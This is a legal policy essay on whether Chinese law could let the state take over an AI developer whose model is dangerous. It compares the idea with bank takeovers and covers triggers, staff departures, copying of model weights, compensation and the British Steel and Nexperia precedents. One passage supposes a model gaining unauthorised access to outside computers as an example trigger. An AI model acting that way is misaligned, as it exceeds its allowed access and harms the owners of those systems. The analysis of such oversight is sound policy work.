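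Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe this 2024 draft as flexible and tiered, and the Model AI Law, a rival expert proposal, as centralised and precautionary. Even the flexible draft contains a takeover clause, which suggests that the idea would not shock Chinese AI lawyers.

The newest expert draft, which Zhejiang University published in October 2026, seems to focus on other issues. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) introduces it with questions about copyright in training data, liability for a model's errors, and face-swapped videos. Scholars told Caixin that it also addresses companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work and too many procedures before launch.

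Proposals for the state to run AI developers have come mostly from the United States. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would draw the leading laboratories into a national project. Convergence Analysis, a research group, argued in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) that the government would more likely gain control gradually, through many separate policies. Neither work contains a draft statute or a resolution procedure like the one for banks.

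### An amendment or a State Council regulation

An amendment could be faster than a new law. The Legislation Law lets the NPCSC vote after a single session on a partial amendment with broad support, or in an emergency. Lawmakers used this route for the small amendments of 6 November 2026, but it would be poorly suited to creating a power to displace a company's board.

The Cybersecurity Law is probably the best candidate, because it already has an article on AI and a system of penalties for network operators. The Emergency Response Law contains requisition powers, but it relies mainly on local governments, few of which could assess a large model. Lawmakers have shown they will add AI rules to an older statute. According to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026), the draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law has a chapter on autonomous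 vehicles.

Lawmakers could also write a separate statute for AI emergencies. According to Zhao's report, the NPCSC passed a law on public health emergencies in 2025, drawing on the country's experience of epidemic control. That law came after the crisis, and an AI emergency law might also come after an AI crisis.

In an emergency, the NPCSC could act within weeks. On 24 February 2020, early in the COVID-19 epidemic, it banned eating wild land animals and trading them for food, by a decision that took effect the same day. The ban closed many lawful farms, and the NPCSC told local governments to give the farmers "some compensation". It could pass a decision on one AI developer in the same way, though it would have little time to add safeguards.

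A State Council regulation would work best in support of a law. The 2008 regulations on failing securities firms are a good model, because they fill in the details of a takeover power already in the Securities Law. Without a similar provision in an AI law or an authorisation from the NPCSC, the State Council would have to argue that a takeover is an ordinary compulsory measure that needs no law, and a developer could make a strong case against this under the Legislation Law.

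### The bank model applied to an AI developer

| Element | What bank takeovers rely on | Nearest equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Approval of the bank, its large shareholders and its managers | Safety assessment and filing for some public services |
| Trigger | A credit crisis | A serious incident, or refusal to obey a safety order |
| Protected class | Depositors and other customers | Users, businesses that depend on the model, and the public |
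| People to run it | Officials, with another bank as custodian | The developer's own engineers, or a competitor's |
| Transferable assets | Loans, deposits and branches | Weights, data, chips and contracts |
| Money | Deposit insurance fund, PBoC loans, provinces | No fund |
| Exit | Recovery, merger or bankruptcy | Return to the owners, sale, or deletion of the model |

If a bank's owners object to a takeover, the state can reply that they accepted close supervision in return for a licence to take deposits. AI developers have not agreed to anything similar. Their filings under the 2023 generative AI measures concern services for the public, so a developer that uses a model only internally may have nothing to file.

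*The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, June 2025) proposes a licensing and registration system with a negative list. Developers would presumably need a licence only for listed activities, and a takeover clause could be a condition of that licence.

Lawmakers could also define the covered companies by the computing power used to train their models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Such a threshold is easy to apply, but it can only identify companies worth watching, because a harmless model may take as much computing power to train as one that helps people attack a power grid.

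The trigger for a takeover would therefore have to depend on events or test results. Lawmakers could start with a list of harms, though *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal 二十一世紀, argues against building AI legislation around lists of risks. It traces many risks to a mismatch between what a system can do (能) and its intelligence (智), and calls for rules that fit both to the task. On that view, a model that can break into computers would be a bigger concern if it worked without supervision than if engineers approved each step. The idea is sensible but hard to turn into a legal test.

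A more practical trigger would combine a serious incident with a failure to contain it. For example, the regulator could act if a model had gained access to outside computers without permission and the developer had not stopped it within 24 hours of an order. Both facts are fairly easy to prove, but the worst harm might occur in those 24 hours. Banking law deals with this problem by letting the regulator act on a possible crisis. However, a banking regulator can examine loans and deposits, while tests of an AI model's future behaviour are much less settled.

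The people whom a takeover of an AI developer should protect may also want different things, whereas a bank's depositors all want their money. A hospital that relies on the developer's model wants the service to continue, while a company whose network the model has attacked wants it shut down. A statute would have to specify whose interests come first. Putting public safety first seems right, but the takeover group would then sometimes have to deliberately harm the developer's own customers, which a bank's takeover group seldom has to do.

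### Staff can leave and weights can be copied

China Construction Bank could run Baoshang because banks do broadly similar work. A large AI developer may have only a few hundred people who understand how its newest model works. Article 37 of the Labour Contract Law lets employees resign with 30 days' notice, so the developer's most important engineers could be gone within about a month of a takeover. The takeover group could enforce non-compete agreements against some of them for up to two years, and the state could perhaps stop them from leaving the country, but neither step would make them do good work.

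A competing developer could supply replacements, but it would learn the company's secrets. A custodian at a bank sees customer lists and loan files, while one at an AI developer would see training methods and perhaps the model weights, which may account for most of the company's value. State laboratories would be safer if they had enough people with experience of models as large as the company's.

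A further problem is that model weights are computer files, which can be copied and moved, while a bank's buildings and loan contracts stay where they are and its borrowers cannot duplicate a debt. According to the technology news site IT之家, an NDRC spokesperson said in July 2026 that Chinese companies including DeepSeek and Moonshot had released models with around a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, such a model takes up about one terabyte, which someone could copy in less than 14 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second.

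Announcing a takeover publicly, as regulators do with banks, could give the developer's managers time to copy the model weights. The takeover group would therefore need control of the servers and access keys before the managers knew of the decision, and it would still have to find out whether anyone had made a copy earlier. If the developer had already published the weights, as DeepSeek and Moonshot have with some models, the group could control future versions but not the copies in circulation.

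Many developers run their models on machines rented from cloud providers. Taking over a developer would give the takeover group the developer's contract with its provider, but no power over the provider itself. The statute would therefore need to require cloud companies to preserve data and follow the group's instructions.

### A dangerous model is not an insolvent company

When a bank is insolvent, examiners can estimate the loss, the law can divide it between shareholders, creditors and funds, and money can replace lost deposits. Keeping the bank open usually protects its customers. A dangerous AI developer, by contrast, may be solvent and profitable. The harm may fall on people who never dealt with it, and money can't reverse the release of a dangerous model. Keeping the system running may also make things worse.

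The difference also changes what the state would owe the owners. Shares in a deeply insolvent bank are worth nothing, so a takeover costs the owners little. Suppose an AI developer is worth 200 billion yuan before a takeover and 120 billion afterwards. An independent valuer attributes 50 billion of the fall to the discovery that the developer's main model is unsafe to sell. The other 30 billion was lost because the takeover drove away customers and engineers.

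The owners have a weak claim to the 50 billion, since they had no right to sell a dangerous product. They have a better claim to the 30 billion, especially if the regulator acted on a mistaken warning. The April 2022 draft of the Financial Stability Law had a similar rule, which compared creditors' losses with what they would have lost in a liquidation. The calculation would be much harder for an AI developer, because there may be no similar company to compare it with.

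A takeover group would also need money to cover the developer's running costs, and no industry fund exists to provide it. If the developer spends 600 million yuan a month and the group suspends its public service, the group would need 7.2 billion yuan to keep the rest of the company running for a year.

It is equally hard to define when a takeover should end. A bank recovers when it has enough capital and its customers trust it again, but a model doesn't become safe just because time passes. The group could return the company after the developer had retrained the model and passed outside tests, or the regulator could order the model deleted and return the rest of the company. Two years, the limit for a bank, would probably be too long, because the developer's models would be out of date by then and the owners would get back a company with little left to sell.

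Insolvency could still justify a takeover if hospitals or power companies depended on a bankrupt developer's model. Bank law would be a better guide in that case, since the aim would be to keep the service running until a buyer took it on. Article 16 of the 2024 scholars' draft already has that aim. Lawmakers would do better to write separate rules for continuity and for danger than to put both under one trigger.

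For many dangers, rectification may be a better model than takeover. A team inside the company could control access to the weights, approve or refuse new training runs and order a shutdown, while the engineers kept their jobs and their managers. Officials would take over the company fully only if its managers obstructed the team or could no longer run the company. Rectification would reduce the risk of resignations, but officials would need to understand the work well enough to notice when the engineers were misleading them.

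### What Britain and the Netherlands did

Other countries have given ministers control over industrial companies without first changing who owned them. In April 2025 the British Parliament passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act in one day to stop British Steel's blast furnaces at Scunthorpe from closing. The act lets a minister give a steel company orders about its plant and, if it disobeys, take control of the plant and run it. British Steel's Chinese owner, Jingye, kept its shares.

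In September 2025 the Dutch government applied a 1952 statute, the Goods Availability Act, to Nexperia, a chipmaker with a Chinese parent, Wingtech. The order let the minister block or reverse harmful company decisions for up to a year, but it did not appoint new managers. An Amsterdam court separately suspended the chief executive and placed almost all the shares under a custodian's management. Nexperia's Chinese unit then told its staff to follow local managers instead of the Dutch head office, and the minister suspended the order in November.

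Both cases support the view that a legislature can separate control from ownership outside finance. But the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe can't be moved quickly, which makes that case less like an AI developer. Nexperia is closer, because its value depended on people and factories in another country that did not accept the order.

### The case for a statute

A statute would be useful mainly because officials facing a dangerous model would probably do something anyway. Without a suitable law, they might combine a cybersecurity suspension, a requisition of chips and pressure on the founders. The owners would then have several decisions to challenge, no clear end date and little idea of what compensation to expect. A takeover law could improve on the banking statutes, which leave most of these points open. It would need at least the following provisions:

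- The law defines which developers it covers, and bases the trigger on a serious incident, failed safety tests or a refusal to obey an order.
- The first term is short, perhaps 60 days, and only a higher body such as the State Council can extend it.
- The regulator must give a court or an independent panel its evidence within a few days, in secret if necessary.
- The takeover group may not sell the company or share its weights with a competitor without separate approval.
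- The state compensates owners for losses that go beyond the effects of the danger itself.
- The regulator ends the takeover when it has contained the danger, even if the term has not run out.

A credible takeover power could also make takeovers rarer, because a founder who might lose control of the company for 60 days has a good reason to obey a shutdown order. The fines in the Cybersecurity Law would hardly matter to a large developer.

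### The case against

Investors would demand a higher return from AI developers. If they thought a developer had a 2% chance of being taken over each year, and expected to lose half their money in a takeover, their expected loss would be 1% a year. They might accept that for a company with fast-growing sales, but they would not know the true probability, and they would assume a higher one if the law were vague about what triggers a takeover. Founders could also move abroad before their companies became important, as the founders of Manus did when they moved it to Singapore. Full compensation would reduce the problem, but the government would have to fund it.

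A more serious objection is that officials could abuse the power. A bank regulator gains little by taking over a healthy bank, because the bank's main assets are loans that other banks can make. A successful AI developer has model weights and engineers that officials, the army or a state-owned competitor might want. A local government that had invested in one developer could have a motive to call a competing developer dangerous. Courts would struggle to test such a claim, because the evidence would be technical and often secret, and they already defer heavily to financial regulators.

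The state may also have enough informal influence already to do without a formal takeover power. Officials can summon a company's managers for talks, delay its approvals or stop its founders from travelling. Since 2021, a state-backed investor has owned 1% of an important Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, with the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. HNA and Evergrande accepted government working groups without any published takeover decision. Most founders of Chinese AI developers would presumably agree quickly to a similar request. A formal law would bring deadlines, duties and lawsuits that officials may prefer to avoid.

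That gives the owners a reason to favour a statute, because informal control leaves them nothing to challenge in court. Informal control also works only if managers can still carry out instructions. If the founders had left the country, or the engineers had split into rival groups and nobody knew who held the access keys, officials would need the power to appoint someone else to run the company, which informal instructions to the board would not give them.
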